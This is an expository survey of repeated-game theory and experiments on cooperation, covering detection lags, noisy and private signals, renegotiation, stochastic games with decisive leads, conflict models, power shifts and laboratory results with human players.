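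Slow reactions make cooperation harder to sustain. Let L be the detection lag in rounds, so that L = 1 is the usual case in which punishment begins in the next round. Against a trigger player, a defector gains 1 point in each of the L rounds before punishment and loses 1 point in every round after that. The discounted gain is (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) and the discounted loss is δ^L/(1 − δ), so cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ^L is at least 0.5.

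A lag also increases the loss from misplaced trust, because someone who cooperates with a defector loses a point in each of L rounds. The minimum belief becomes (1 − δ^L)/δ^L.

| Detection lag (rounds) | Lowest discount factor that allows cooperation | Average length of game this requires, if players are perfectly patient | Minimum belief when the discount factor is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds | 0.11 |
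| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 rounds | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.7 rounds | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 10.6 rounds | None is enough |
| 10 | 0.93 | 14.9 rounds | None is enough |

With the discount factor held at 0.9, defection becomes risk-dominant once the lag reaches four rounds. At seven rounds, the players cannot sustain cooperation even if they trust each other completely.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition for states that can act at any time. The condition depends on the lag multiplied by the rate at which the states discount the future, so halving the lag helps enforcement as much as halving that rate. Fearon's lag includes both the time needed to notice cheating and the time needed to respond. If states could do both instantly, cheating would bring no gain.

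Players may also learn of a defection after an unpredictable delay, so that one knows about it before the other. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to such cases by having players wait before they respond. Cooperation is therefore still possible with random delays, but it requires more patience.

### Noisy signals

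Players sometimes never find out for certain what the others did. Two firms that have agreed to restrict output may see only the market price, which falls if one of them overproduces but also when demand is weak. Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel of this kind in 1984. In their equilibrium, a sufficiently low price sets off a price war for a fixed period, although no firm has cheated.

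When players can't tell who defected, the threat of punishment can lower their payoffs even if everyone cooperates. Suppose each player gets 2 points a round when both cooperate, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3. After each round, both see the same signal, which is bad 10 percent of the time if both cooperated and 50 percent of the time if one of them defected, but doesn't show which one. Defecting gains 1 point and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.4, so to deter it, a bad signal must reduce each player's future payoffs by at least 1/0.4, or 2.5 points. Players who always cooperate still see a bad signal in one round out of ten, so they lose at least 0.25 points a round on average. They can therefore get at most 1.75 points a round instead of 2, however patient they are.

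When a bad signal comes, each player can be confident that the other cooperated, since neither had a reason to do anything else. They still have to carry out the punishment, because excusing bad signals would also mean excusing defection.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a less informative signal, which is good 90 percent of the time if both players cooperate and 80 percent if one defects. At the common payoffs, a bad signal would then have to reduce each player's payoff by 10 points. Players who always cooperated would lose an average of 1 point a round, which is all they gain from cooperating.

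As Cavounidis and colleagues explain, the loss arises because the signal cannot be traced to one player, so the punishment has to fall on both. If signals pointed to one player more than the other, the players could shift future payoffs from the suspect to the other player instead of lowering payoffs for both. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that the folk theorem still holds with noisy public signals if they are informative enough about who did what. Very patient players can then come close to full cooperation, even though they sometimes penalize someone who did nothing wrong.

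Cooperation is harder to sustain when signals are private, meaning that each player sees only their own. Suppose the errors in the two signals are independent. A player who expects the other to cooperate will attribute a bad signal to chance, and punishing would start a conflict that the other player has no reason to expect. The player will therefore punish only if punishing and overlooking the signal are worth exactly the same. Known equilibria make them equal by adjusting future payoffs to the exact discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that if a strategy must work for all sufficiently high discount factors, the only equilibrium outcome in such a prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

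### Larger groups

With more players, ending cooperation to punish a defector also hurts many players who did nothing wrong. Suppose each player gets 1 point, plus 2 points times the share of the other players who cooperate, and loses 1 point for cooperating. With two players, these are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. With ten, everyone gets 2 if all cooperate. If one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other nine get 1.78 each.

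In the two-player game, the victim of a defector gets 0 and can raise that to 1 by defecting too. If the nine cooperators all respond to a lone defector by defecting, each one's payoff falls from 1.78 to 1. Everyone using the trigger strategy is still an equilibrium, with the same threshold of 0.5, because a player who expects everyone else to defect does best to defect as well. But the nine would be better off if they all kept cooperating. The same is true of the remaining cooperators when there are two, three or four defectors. Once half the group has defected, they would be better off if cooperation ended. A potential defector who understands this may not take the threat to end cooperation seriously.

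The group therefore needs what Rasmusen describes as a way to punish a defector without punishing itself, such as excluding them from the benefits. To do this, its members must know who defected. Noise also does more damage in a larger group. If each player's cooperation has a 1 percent chance per round of looking like defection, two players will face a false alarm in about 2 percent of rounds, and ten players in nearly 10 percent.

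### The temptation to renegotiate

Two players who can talk to each other also have a reason to call off a punishment. Suppose p is 0.6 and one of two trigger players defects. Each can now expect 2.5 points from permanent mutual defection, or 5 if they agree to resume cooperation. If both expect to make such an agreement at once, a defector gets 3 points now and an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3 later, for a total of 6. This is more than the 5 from never defecting, so the prospect of forgiveness removes the deterrent. Subgame perfection does not prevent this problem, because it excludes only threats that a player would abandon alone, not those that both would agree to abandon.

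One remedy is a punishment that the injured player would not want to waive. After a defection, the defector could cooperate for one round while the injured player defects, and then both could go back to cooperating. At p = 0.6, the injured player gets 3 + 3 = 6 from the punishment and would get only 5 by forgiving immediately. The defector gets 0 + 3 = 3 by accepting the punishment and would get only 2.8 by refusing for a round and making amends in the next. The original defection also leaves the defector worse off, since it brings 3 + 0 + 0.36 × 5 = 4.8 instead of the 5 from continued cooperation.

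Two patient players can therefore sustain cooperation even when they can renegotiate. Friedman and Oprea report a similar conclusion from James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod, who found in 1993 that equilibria that survive renegotiation can support almost any outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as mutual defection. In the example, however, the defector makes amends only because the injured player can still withhold cooperation.

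### Which agreement?

In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski argues that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts, because the parties meet again, have reputations to protect, can make contracts or know something about how the other thinks. He sees the main difficulty as choosing among cooperative arrangements, since there are usually several and the parties disagree about which to pursue.

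Demski illustrates this with two friends who want to meet at a pub. At Alice's favourite, she gets 20 and Bob gets 10, and at Bob's favourite the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, but each friend has a reason to hold out for their own favourite. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alice might threaten permanent defection unless Bob accepts an arrangement that favours her, while Bob makes the opposite threat. They end up in mutual defection, although both would have preferred either arrangement.

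Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems, and that once the parties agree on a solution, even weak enforcement such as social norms can generally enforce it. A reader tested the argument on five standard examples of the prisoner's dilemma and judged that it fitted four: climate negotiations, personal relationships, the nuclear arms race and, with some stretching, doping in sport. The exception was advertising by rival firms, which face legal limits on what they can discuss. One person's informal judgement does not establish that enforcement is usually easier than reaching agreement. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection lag of seven rounds, even two reasonable players have no enforceable agreement to bargain over.

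Fearon treats bargaining and enforcement as two stages of the same problem. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms of the chosen deal. Each state prefers a different deal, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives way. A longer shadow of the future makes either deal easier to enforce. It also makes getting the preferred deal more valuable, since the winner will benefit from it for longer, and makes delay matter less by comparison.

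In one of Fearon's examples, each state gets 1 a year from its preferred deal, 0 from the other deal and −5 while there is no agreement. If the states discount the future at 10 percent a year, the expected delay in the least efficient equilibrium is one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63 percent. Halving the discount rate to 5 percent doubles the expected delay to two years and lowers that chance to about 39 percent.

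The terms of an agreement also affect how easily it can be enforced. If an agreement in the common matrix gave one side 2.5 and the other 1.5 for mutual cooperation, the disadvantaged side would need a discount factor of at least (3 − 1.5)/(3 − 1), or 0.75, to keep to it, compared with 0.5 under equal terms. A side that wins better terms by holding out may therefore get a deal that is more likely to break down.

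Fearon applies the model to the arms race of the 1950s. Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred an unconstrained race to any agreement they could get. Fearon instead sees a contest of endurance. He cites a 1955 memo by the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon acknowledges that difficulties of verification also hindered agreement, but considers them the smaller obstacle. He warns against judging their importance from negotiations alone, because states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously.

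The result depends on how the states bargain. Fearon allows them only two possible deals, and concedes that when they can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, they agree immediately in standard models. When they are unsure of each other's costs, long delays can reappear, but it is theoretically unclear whether patience lengthens them. His historical evidence is only suggestive, since he had no good way to measure how much governments discounted the future. Fearon also notes that bargaining can resume after an agreement if relative power shifts, because one side may threaten to return to noncooperation unless it gets better terms.

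## Theory: when defection can win lasting power

In every game considered so far, a defection leaves the players' positions unchanged, so the victim can still punish the defector. In an arms race, a defector that accelerates for a time while its rival does not might grow strong enough to escape punishment.

### Games that change with play

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In each round the game is in some state, which determines the payoffs. The state and the players' actions together determine how likely each state is in the next round, so actions in one round can change later payoffs. A state can represent things like technological innovations, savings and capital stocks (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, 2009). An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

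In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, Dutta (1995) proved that cooperation among sufficiently patient players can be an equilibrium in many of these games too. The theorem requires that, as the discount factor approaches one, the average payoffs the players can reach approach limits that are the same from every starting state. The same must be true of the lowest payoff to which the others can hold each player. Irreducible games, in which no player can single-handedly prevent the game from reaching any of its states, meet this condition.

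*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) extended the theorem to noisy public signals, again for games in which the starting state makes no difference in the long run. That condition holds whenever the game can always return to some particular state, whatever the players do.

In an example from Hörner and colleagues, a game has two players and two states, and the state determines which player is the giver. The giver can either give, which yields nothing for the giver and 3 points for the other player, or not give, which yields 1 point for each. A giver who gives remains the giver in the next round with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't give remains the giver with probability 0.1. A player who gives therefore loses a point now and is more likely to stay in the worse position. Very patient players can still average close to 1.5 points each,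 which is what they would get if both always gave, because each giver expects to receive later. If the roles were permanent, the giver would never get anything back and would have no reason to give.

According to *Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019), players can punish and reward one another flexibly through later payoffs when long-run payoffs don't depend on the starting point. Permanent dominance removes this flexibility because it is an absorbing state, meaning one the players can never leave. If one player gets 3 a round in such a state and the other gets 0, no later choice can bring them back to 2 each. The starting state then matters however patient the players are, so Dutta's condition fails.

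Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game is the first round of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. Adding later rounds therefore makes cooperation possible only if those rounds give the players some way to respond. When the condition fails, these folk theorems no longer guarantee cooperation, but it may still be possible, depending on the payoffs.

Dutta's theorem may not apply even when a lead will eventually end, because it assumes players so patient that the wait for the state to change hardly matters to them. A government that looks ten years ahead would not be that patient about a rival's fifty-year lead. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study players who interact very often, while their impatience and the rate at which the state changes stay fixed. They prove a folk theorem for this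 case too, but have to redefine which payoffs the players can reach.

### A decisive lead in the common matrix

A made-up example shows how the prospect of a decisive lead affects cooperation. Suppose that two perfectly patient players use the common matrix, and that a player who defects while the other cooperates wins a decisive lead with probability w. In every later round, the leader gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both defect, neither gains a lead.

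Against a trigger player, steady cooperation is still worth 2/(1 − p). A defector gets 3 at once. In each later round the defector gets 3 with probability w and 1 with probability 1 − w, or 1 + 2w on average, so defecting is worth 3 + p(1 + 2w)/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good if

2 ≥ 3(1 − p) + p(1 + 2w), which simplifies to p(1 − w) ≥ 0.5.

The left-hand side, s = p(1 − w), is the probability that another round follows in which the defector can still be punished. It replaces p in the original condition for cooperation, p ≥ 0.5.

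The prospect of a lead also makes misplaced trust more costly. A player who opens with cooperation against someone who always defects gets 0 in the first round, and gets 1 in later rounds only if the defector has not won the lead. This is worth s/(1 − p), compared with 1/(1 − p) from defecting at the start, so the loss is (1 − s)/(1 − p). The gain from cooperating with a trigger player is (2s − 1)/(1 − p). If q is again the probability of meeting a trigger player, opening with cooperation pays when

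q(2s − 1) ≥ (1 − q)(1 − s), which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − s)/s.

The table shows the results when p is 0.9, so that the game lasts ten rounds on average.

| Chance that a lone defection wins the lead (w) | s | Minimum belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | Stag hunt; cooperation risk-dominant |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.39 | Stag hunt; cooperation risk-dominant |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Stag hunt; defection risk-dominant |
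| 4/9 | 0.5 | 1 | Cooperation is only just an equilibrium |

When the chance of a lead, w, is one in three, the players need as much trust as in Skyrms's game, which lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at that point, but it stops being risk-dominant once w exceeds about 0.26.

A longer game also does less to reduce the need for trust when defection can win a lead. Without a lead, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point regardless of the game's length. With w at one third, that player loses 4 points when p is 0.9 and 34 when p is 0.99, because the defector may shut them out of every later round. However long the game lasts, the minimum belief never falls below w/(1 − w), which is one half here.

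Slow detection also does more damage when defection can win a lead, because each unanswered round gives the defector another chance to win it. With a detection lag of L rounds, cooperation requires s^L to be at least 0.5. When p is 0.9 and no lead is possible, the players can tolerate a lag of six rounds. If each unanswered round gives the defector a 10 percent chance of a lead, they can tolerate only three.

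### When the lead is a larger prize

So far the leader has received 3 a round, no more than a player gets by exploiting a cooperator. Suppose instead that the leader gets 10 a round. Defecting is then worth 3 + p(1 + 9w)/(1 − p), and cooperation is an equilibrium only if

p(2 − 9w) ≥ 1.

Cooperation requires p to be at least 0.65 if w is 0.05, and at least 0.91 if w is 0.1. If w is one ninth, cooperation requires a game that is certain never to end, and if w is any higher, the players cannot sustain cooperation however patient they are.

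An extremely patient player cares almost entirely about the long-run average. Cooperation brings 2 a round, while a defector can expect a long-run average of 10w + (1 − w) a round. Defection therefore has the higher average whenever w is above one ninth. If w is 0.2, the defector's average is 2.8. Over the whole game, defection then beats cooperation by 1.8 points when p is 0.5, by 8.2 when p is 0.9, and by 80.2 when p is 0.99.

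The prospect of a decisive lead can therefore undermine cooperation in two ways. It can shorten the shadow of the future, because a successful defector escapes punishment and so later rounds do less to deter defection. Greater patience or faster detection can sometimes make up for this. The prospect of a lead can also make the prize for defecting so large that later rounds become a reason to defect, and patience then strengthens the temptation. Even a leader's payoff of 3 is large enough if w is above one half, since the defector's long-run average is then more than 2.

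The prize threatens cooperation less if the lead can be lost. In this version, w is still 0.2 and the leader's payoff is still 10, but after each round of dominance there is a 10 percent chance that the lead ends, after which both players defect for the rest of the game. Cooperation is an equilibrium again if p is at least 0.91, an average game length of 11 rounds. If the chance of losing the lead is only 1 percent, p must be at least about 0.988, an average of 83 rounds. Patience can therefore sustain cooperation again, but only if the players give enough weight to the rounds after the lead would end.

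A shared risk of catastrophe can deter defection even when punishment cannot. Suppose the lead is again permanent, but a lone defection also carries a one-time risk of a catastrophe that leaves both players with nothing in every later round. With w still at 0.2 and the prize at 10, a risk of about 33 percent is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium when p is 0.9, and 29 percent is enough when p is 0.99. Nobody has to carry out this penalty, so a decisive lead does not protect the defector from it. A larger prize would require a higher risk to deter defection.

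### Patience as a cause of conflict

Economists who study conflict have found similar effects in games where players choose how heavily to arm. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents a model in which conflict becomes more wasteful as players value the future more. Conflict is also more wasteful when players start with more resources, when those resources could grow faster, and when conflict is more effective.

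Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued in 2000 that a longer shadow of the future could make two sides prefer war to a settlement. Their 2007 survey, *Economics of Conflict*, presents a simplified version of the model. Two sides compete for a resource in each of two periods. They first choose how much to spend on arms, then either divide the resource or fight over it. War destroys part of the resource in both periods, but it also eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer has to arm. If the sides settle, both have to arm again in the second period.

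War destroys value, so settlement is always better in the short run. Over two periods, war is better if the fraction of the resource that survives it is larger than

(1 + λ)/(1 + λ + λm/2),

where λ is the discount factor and m measures how strongly arms affect the chance of winning. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms. If the sides value the second period as much as the first, they then prefer war whenever it destroys less than 20 percent of the resource. At a discount factor of 0.5 the limit falls to 14 percent, and at 0.1 to 4 percent.

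This result depends on the two sides being unable to enforce a long-term agreement on arms. War is attractive because it saves the winner the cost of arming in the future. If the sides could enforce an agreement to disarm, there would be no such cost to save, and a destructive war between equals would leave both worse off on average. The result also depends on war changing their future positions in a way that settlement does not. If the defeated side soon returned at full strength, the winner would gain little from the war.

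*Economics of Conflict* also describes work in which a longer shadow of the future can sustain norms that limit arms, provided the players meet indefinitely and can respond to each other's past behavior. A two-period model leaves little room for such norms, since the players have no reason for restraint in the last period. Some infinite-horizon models also exclude them, by assuming that players respond only to the current state and not to how it came about. So one might suspect that patience leads to war in these models only because they rule out trigger strategies.

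*Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work When It Is Mostly Needed?* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) models two countries that choose in each round how much to arm and then divide a resource in proportion to their arms. If they play only once, each gets half the resource but spends a quarter of it on arms, which leaves it with a quarter. If neither arms, each keeps half, but a country that secretly acquired even a token force could take everything. By the usual formula, the countries can sustain peace without arms if their discount factor, the weight they give the next round relative to the current one, is above (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4), or two thirds. Peace remains possible when the resource's value varies from round to round, provided the countries are patient enough to resist the temptation to arm when that value is high.

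Caro-Burnett and colleagues then add an occasional opportunity for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser, at a cost. Suppose the resource is worth 1 a round, a war destroys half of that round's resource, and eliminating the loser costs 4.5. At a discount factor of 0.7, attacking an unarmed rival and eliminating it brings an average of −0.5 a round, compared with 0.5 from sharing. At 0.95, it brings 0.75. As in the example with a prize of 10, peace can fail because countries are too patient.

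Extremely patient countries always go to war when the opportunity comes. Because each expects the other to do so, they arm so heavily that their combined payoff approaches half of what peace would have brought. Trigger strategies can still limit arms in earlier rounds, but they cannot prevent the war.

Peace becomes possible again if the loser can recover. Let γ be the probability that a defeated country remains out of the contest for another round, and let δ be the discount factor. The future under peace is worth more than the victor's future if δ(2 − γ) is greater than 1. If defeat lasts 20 rounds on average, γ is 0.95 and δ must be above about 0.952. For any fixed γ below 1, permanent peace without arms is an equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

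Another objection, made in *The Costs of Conflict*, is that models of this kind assume heavily armed opponents destroy no more than lightly armed ones. If a longer shadow of the future leads both sides to arm more, it may also make war more destructive and settlement more attractive, so the net effect of patience would be uncertain. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, however, McBride and Skaperdas found more conflict in a laboratory test when the future mattered more.

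### Power shifts and promises

War is costly, so two states should both be able to do better by agreeing on the division they expect a war to produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes fail to do so. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. Second, they may be unable to commit to an agreement that both would prefer to war.

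Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how a shift in power creates a commitment problem. A state that is strong now but expects to weaken could use its strength to lock in a large share of what is at stake. To prevent this, the weaker state must offer at least as much, and may have to promise part of it for later. But once it becomes strong, it will want to break that promise. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

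A made-up example shows how patience matters. Suppose two states divide one unit each round. A war would destroy a tenth of the unit in every round and give the winner the rest permanently. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance from the next round on, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, a round by fighting now. The rising state can offer it the whole unit today. But from the next round on, the rising state could expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, a round by fighting, so it will leave the declining state no more than 0.37.

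At a discount factor of 0.3, the best peaceful offer is worth an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.37, or about 0.81, which is more than the 0.72 from attacking. At 0.9 the offer is worth only about 0.43, so the declining state attacks. It attacks whenever the discount factor is above about 0.44, because generous terms today then do not make up for the poor terms later.

The size of the shift also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 80 to 70 percent, the rising state could credibly leave it 0.73 a round, and peace would be possible at any discount factor. Powell therefore traces the danger to shifts that are both large and rapid. He finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967, because giving way in one such dispute weakens a state in the next.

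A first-strike advantage has the same effect, even if neither state is growing faster than the other. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's argument, a state that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. They object that existing accounts of the commitment problem do not adequately explain how wars end. If a state fights because it cannot trust its rival's promises, it is unclear why it would trust them after a war that the rival survives.

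A state about to fall behind in an AI race would face a similar choice if it expected its rival's lead to be decisive. It could not rely on the leader's promise to share the benefits later, or on being able to punish the leader for breaking it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. The threat of pre-emptive attack could also deter a state from seeking the lead, but only if its rival could detect the attempt and act before the lead became decisive.

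## Experiments with people

Economists test whether people cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium by paying volunteers to play repeated games in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the payoffs and the chance of another round.

### A random end and a new partner

In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the random draw that most later experimenters have used to end games. Their first results suggested that the future matters little. First-round cooperation increased only from 19 to 36 percent when p rose from 0.105 to 0.895. In a second experiment, in 1983, first-round cooperation was 18 percent at the lowest p, 37 percent when p was 0.5 and 29 percent at the highest p. Roth later called the results "equivocal".

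In both experiments, people played against a pre-programmed strategy rather than each other, and their pay was not proportional to their points. They also played only one repeated game at each value of p. Most later experimenters have had people play one another and earn money for every point. When the random draw ends a game, each player starts a new one with a different partner and the same payoffs and odds. Players can then learn how the game works without bringing a dispute with one partner into the next game.

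This learning makes people cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon and more when it is likely to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers to estimate how people would play with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. In a player's first repeated game, raising p from 0.105 to 0.895 increases estimated first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 percent.

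### Random and fixed endings

A higher p also makes games longer on average, so people might cooperate more simply because they expect more rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó separated the two explanations. Some groups played games with a p of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. Others played games with a known length of one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the random games. No two people met more than once, and the order of pairings prevented anyone's choices from influencing a later partner through someone else.

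Players cooperated 9 percent of the time in single-round games and 38 percent when p, the chance of another round, was 3/4. They cooperated more in the first round when the end was random than when they knew the length, even though the expected number of rounds was the same. When they knew the length, they cooperated about as little in the last round as in a single-round game. As players gained experience, cooperation fell in games of known length but rose in some of the games with a random end.

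Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs that differ only slightly. In both, the temptation payoff was 100 points and the sucker's payoff was 10. The reward and punishment payoffs were 65 and 35 in the first set, and 75 and 45 in the second. The threshold for cooperation is 35/65, or about 0.54, with the first set and 25/55, or about 0.45, with the second. When p is 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the second set. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of rounds with the second set and in less than 3 percent with the first.

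That strongly supports the theory's threshold, but 19 percent is still low. The minimum belief needed to make cooperation worthwhile may explain why. With the second set of payoffs, cooperating with a trigger player gains 5 points over the whole game and cooperating with a defector loses 35, so a player would have to be at least 87.5 percent sure of meeting a trigger player.

Other experiments confirm that it matters whether players know when the game will end. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reviewed experiments with a fixed number of rounds and found that cooperation always fell close to zero in the last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette report no similar drop when the end is random. But people often cooperate in the early rounds of fixed-length games, so they do not follow backward induction all the way to the start.

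Ending a game at random does not always produce more cooperation than ending it at a known time. People in an experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues contributed no more to a public good when the end was random than when they knew when it would come, although their contributions fell more sharply towards a known end. Maria Bigoni and colleagues let players change their moves at any moment and found that cooperation could be lower with a random end. However, a known end matters less when players can react so quickly.

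People appear to cooperate in these games mainly because they expect to gain from it later. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, players chose one move to use if the current round was the last and another to use if it was not. They cooperated more when the game might go on, and few returned a partner's cooperation in the last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, risk aversion, gender or training in economics systematically affects how much people cooperate once cooperation can be an equilibrium.

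### How much assurance people need

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports the most direct test of the minimum belief. In the experiment, 266 undergraduates at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The temptation payoff was 50 points, the punishment 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 and p was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six versions of the game. Each student played only one version.

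| p | Reward | Minimum belief | Cooperated in round one, first game | Cooperated in round one, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | None is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, the students' choices were only weakly related to the minimum belief, and more of them cooperated when it was 0.72 than when it was 0.27. Across all the games, cooperation rose as the minimum belief fell, with one small exception.

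How cooperation changed with experience depended on whether it was risk-dominant as well as an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began within a student's first ten rounds of play with games that began after 110 rounds. The cooperation rate fell from 29 to 6 percent where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and from 31 to 22 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. The rate rose from 47 to 71 percent where cooperation was both, although three of the nine groups with risk-dominant cooperation cooperated less in their last game than in their first.

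The same pattern appears in the pooled data, where by the seventh game 56 percent of people opened with cooperation when cooperation was risk-dominant and 16 percent when it was not. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as often as those who play only once.

Risk dominance alone is too coarse a guide to whether people will cooperate. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two experiments with a p of 0.875, but the minimum belief was about 0.05 in one and 0.35 in the other. By the seventh game, 86 percent of people opened with cooperation in the first experiment, compared with about a third in the second.

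The sucker's payoff also affects cooperation, as the minimum belief implies. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a game equivalent to the common matrix with a sucker's payoff of −7 instead of 0. At their p of 3/4, the lower payoff raises the minimum belief from one third to 0.8, and very few people cooperated.

The minimum belief may not be the best predictor. It is closely correlated with another measure, the amount by which p exceeds the level at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, and existing experiments cannot separate the two. Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer the minimum belief for its theoretical properties.

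Chance also affects whether people learn to cooperate. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. They were also 6 points more likely to after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five, although the length of one game doesn't predict the length of the next. Where the minimum belief is close to what people already expect of each other, a few early encounters could therefore lead one group to cooperate and another with identical incentives to defect.

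### Talking, errors and larger groups

If players fail to cooperate because they doubt each other, talking should help. In a stag hunt experiment by Gary Charness in 2000, players reached the better equilibrium when one of them could send the other a message first. Embrey, Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti let partners in a repeated game propose and accept plans that nobody could enforce. In most experiments, a person's first choice predicts how often they cooperate later, but here the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the partners had agreed to cooperate. People may therefore differ less in their willingness to cooperate than in how they deal with uncertainty about others.

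The same experiment tested the worry that players will agree to call off punishments. In one version, players could choose a medium level of effort, which was the most they could sustain if they expected to renegotiate. Few chose it, and most either aimed for full cooperation or defected.

People also cope with errors better than some theory suggests. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight and showed both players only the resulting moves. Cooperation remained about as common as expected without errors, because players became more tolerant. The share of players whose strategies began with cooperation and either delayed punishment or later forgave rose from roughly 47 to 74 percent.

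In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and colleagues, each player received a report of the other's move that was wrong 10 percent of the time. In the later games, 73 percent of players opened with cooperation when both could see both reports, and 61 percent did when each could see only the report they received, compared with 65 percent when there were no errors. Private reports therefore reduced cooperation much less than the strict test of Cavounidis and colleagues would suggest, since the equilibrium that survives it is permanent defection.

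Tolerance has limits, though. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama found that 78 percent of people cooperated in the first round when private signals were 90 percent accurate, but only 44 percent did when accuracy was 60 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect about 44 percent to cooperate in a single round with the same payoffs.

Larger groups have more trouble cooperating. In 1963 Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel reported some cooperation in simulated markets with two firms but none with three. John Duffy and Jack Ochs used payoffs equivalent to the common matrix, with a p of 0.9. According to Dal Bó, they found 55 percent cooperation when partners stayed together and 6 percent when people switched partners after every round without knowing whom they were facing. In theory the groups that switched could also have sustained cooperation, because if everyone who met a defector began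 to defect, the damage would eventually reach the original defector. In the experiment, this threat did not sustain cooperation.

Knowing who defected helps people cooperate. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari put people in groups of four, with a new pairing in every round, and let some groups see everything each member had done. In the second round, people cooperated with 89 percent of new partners who had cooperated with somebody else and with 62 percent of those who had defected. They were harsher when they had been wronged themselves. If they met the same partner again, they cooperated with 96 percent of those who had cooperated with them and 40 percent of those who had defected. By the end, groups that could identify defectors cooperated more than groups that saw the same moves without names.

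### When winning carries forward

A few researchers have let conditions change from round to round. Christian Rojas varied demand in a simulated market and told players the current level before each choice. Players were less likely to cooperate when demand was high and cheating was most profitable, and more likely to cooperate again when demand fell.

McBride and Skaperdas studied a game in which two sides competing for a prize can either settle and keep paying for arms, or fight until one is permanently eliminated. The two-period model in *Economics of Conflict* offers the same choice, but this game has no known end, and fighting destroys part of the prize only in the round in which it happens.

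Suppose the prize is 100 points, each side spends 10 points a round on arms, and a fight between equals destroys a fifth of the prize. Settling gives each side 50 − 10 = 40 points a round. Fighting gives each side 40 − 10 = 30 points in the first round and an average of 50 in each later round, because each side has an even chance of holding the whole prize. Fighting therefore loses 10 points now and gains 10 in every later round, so it is better whenever p is above one half. In the common matrix, cooperation becomes an equilibrium above the same value of p.

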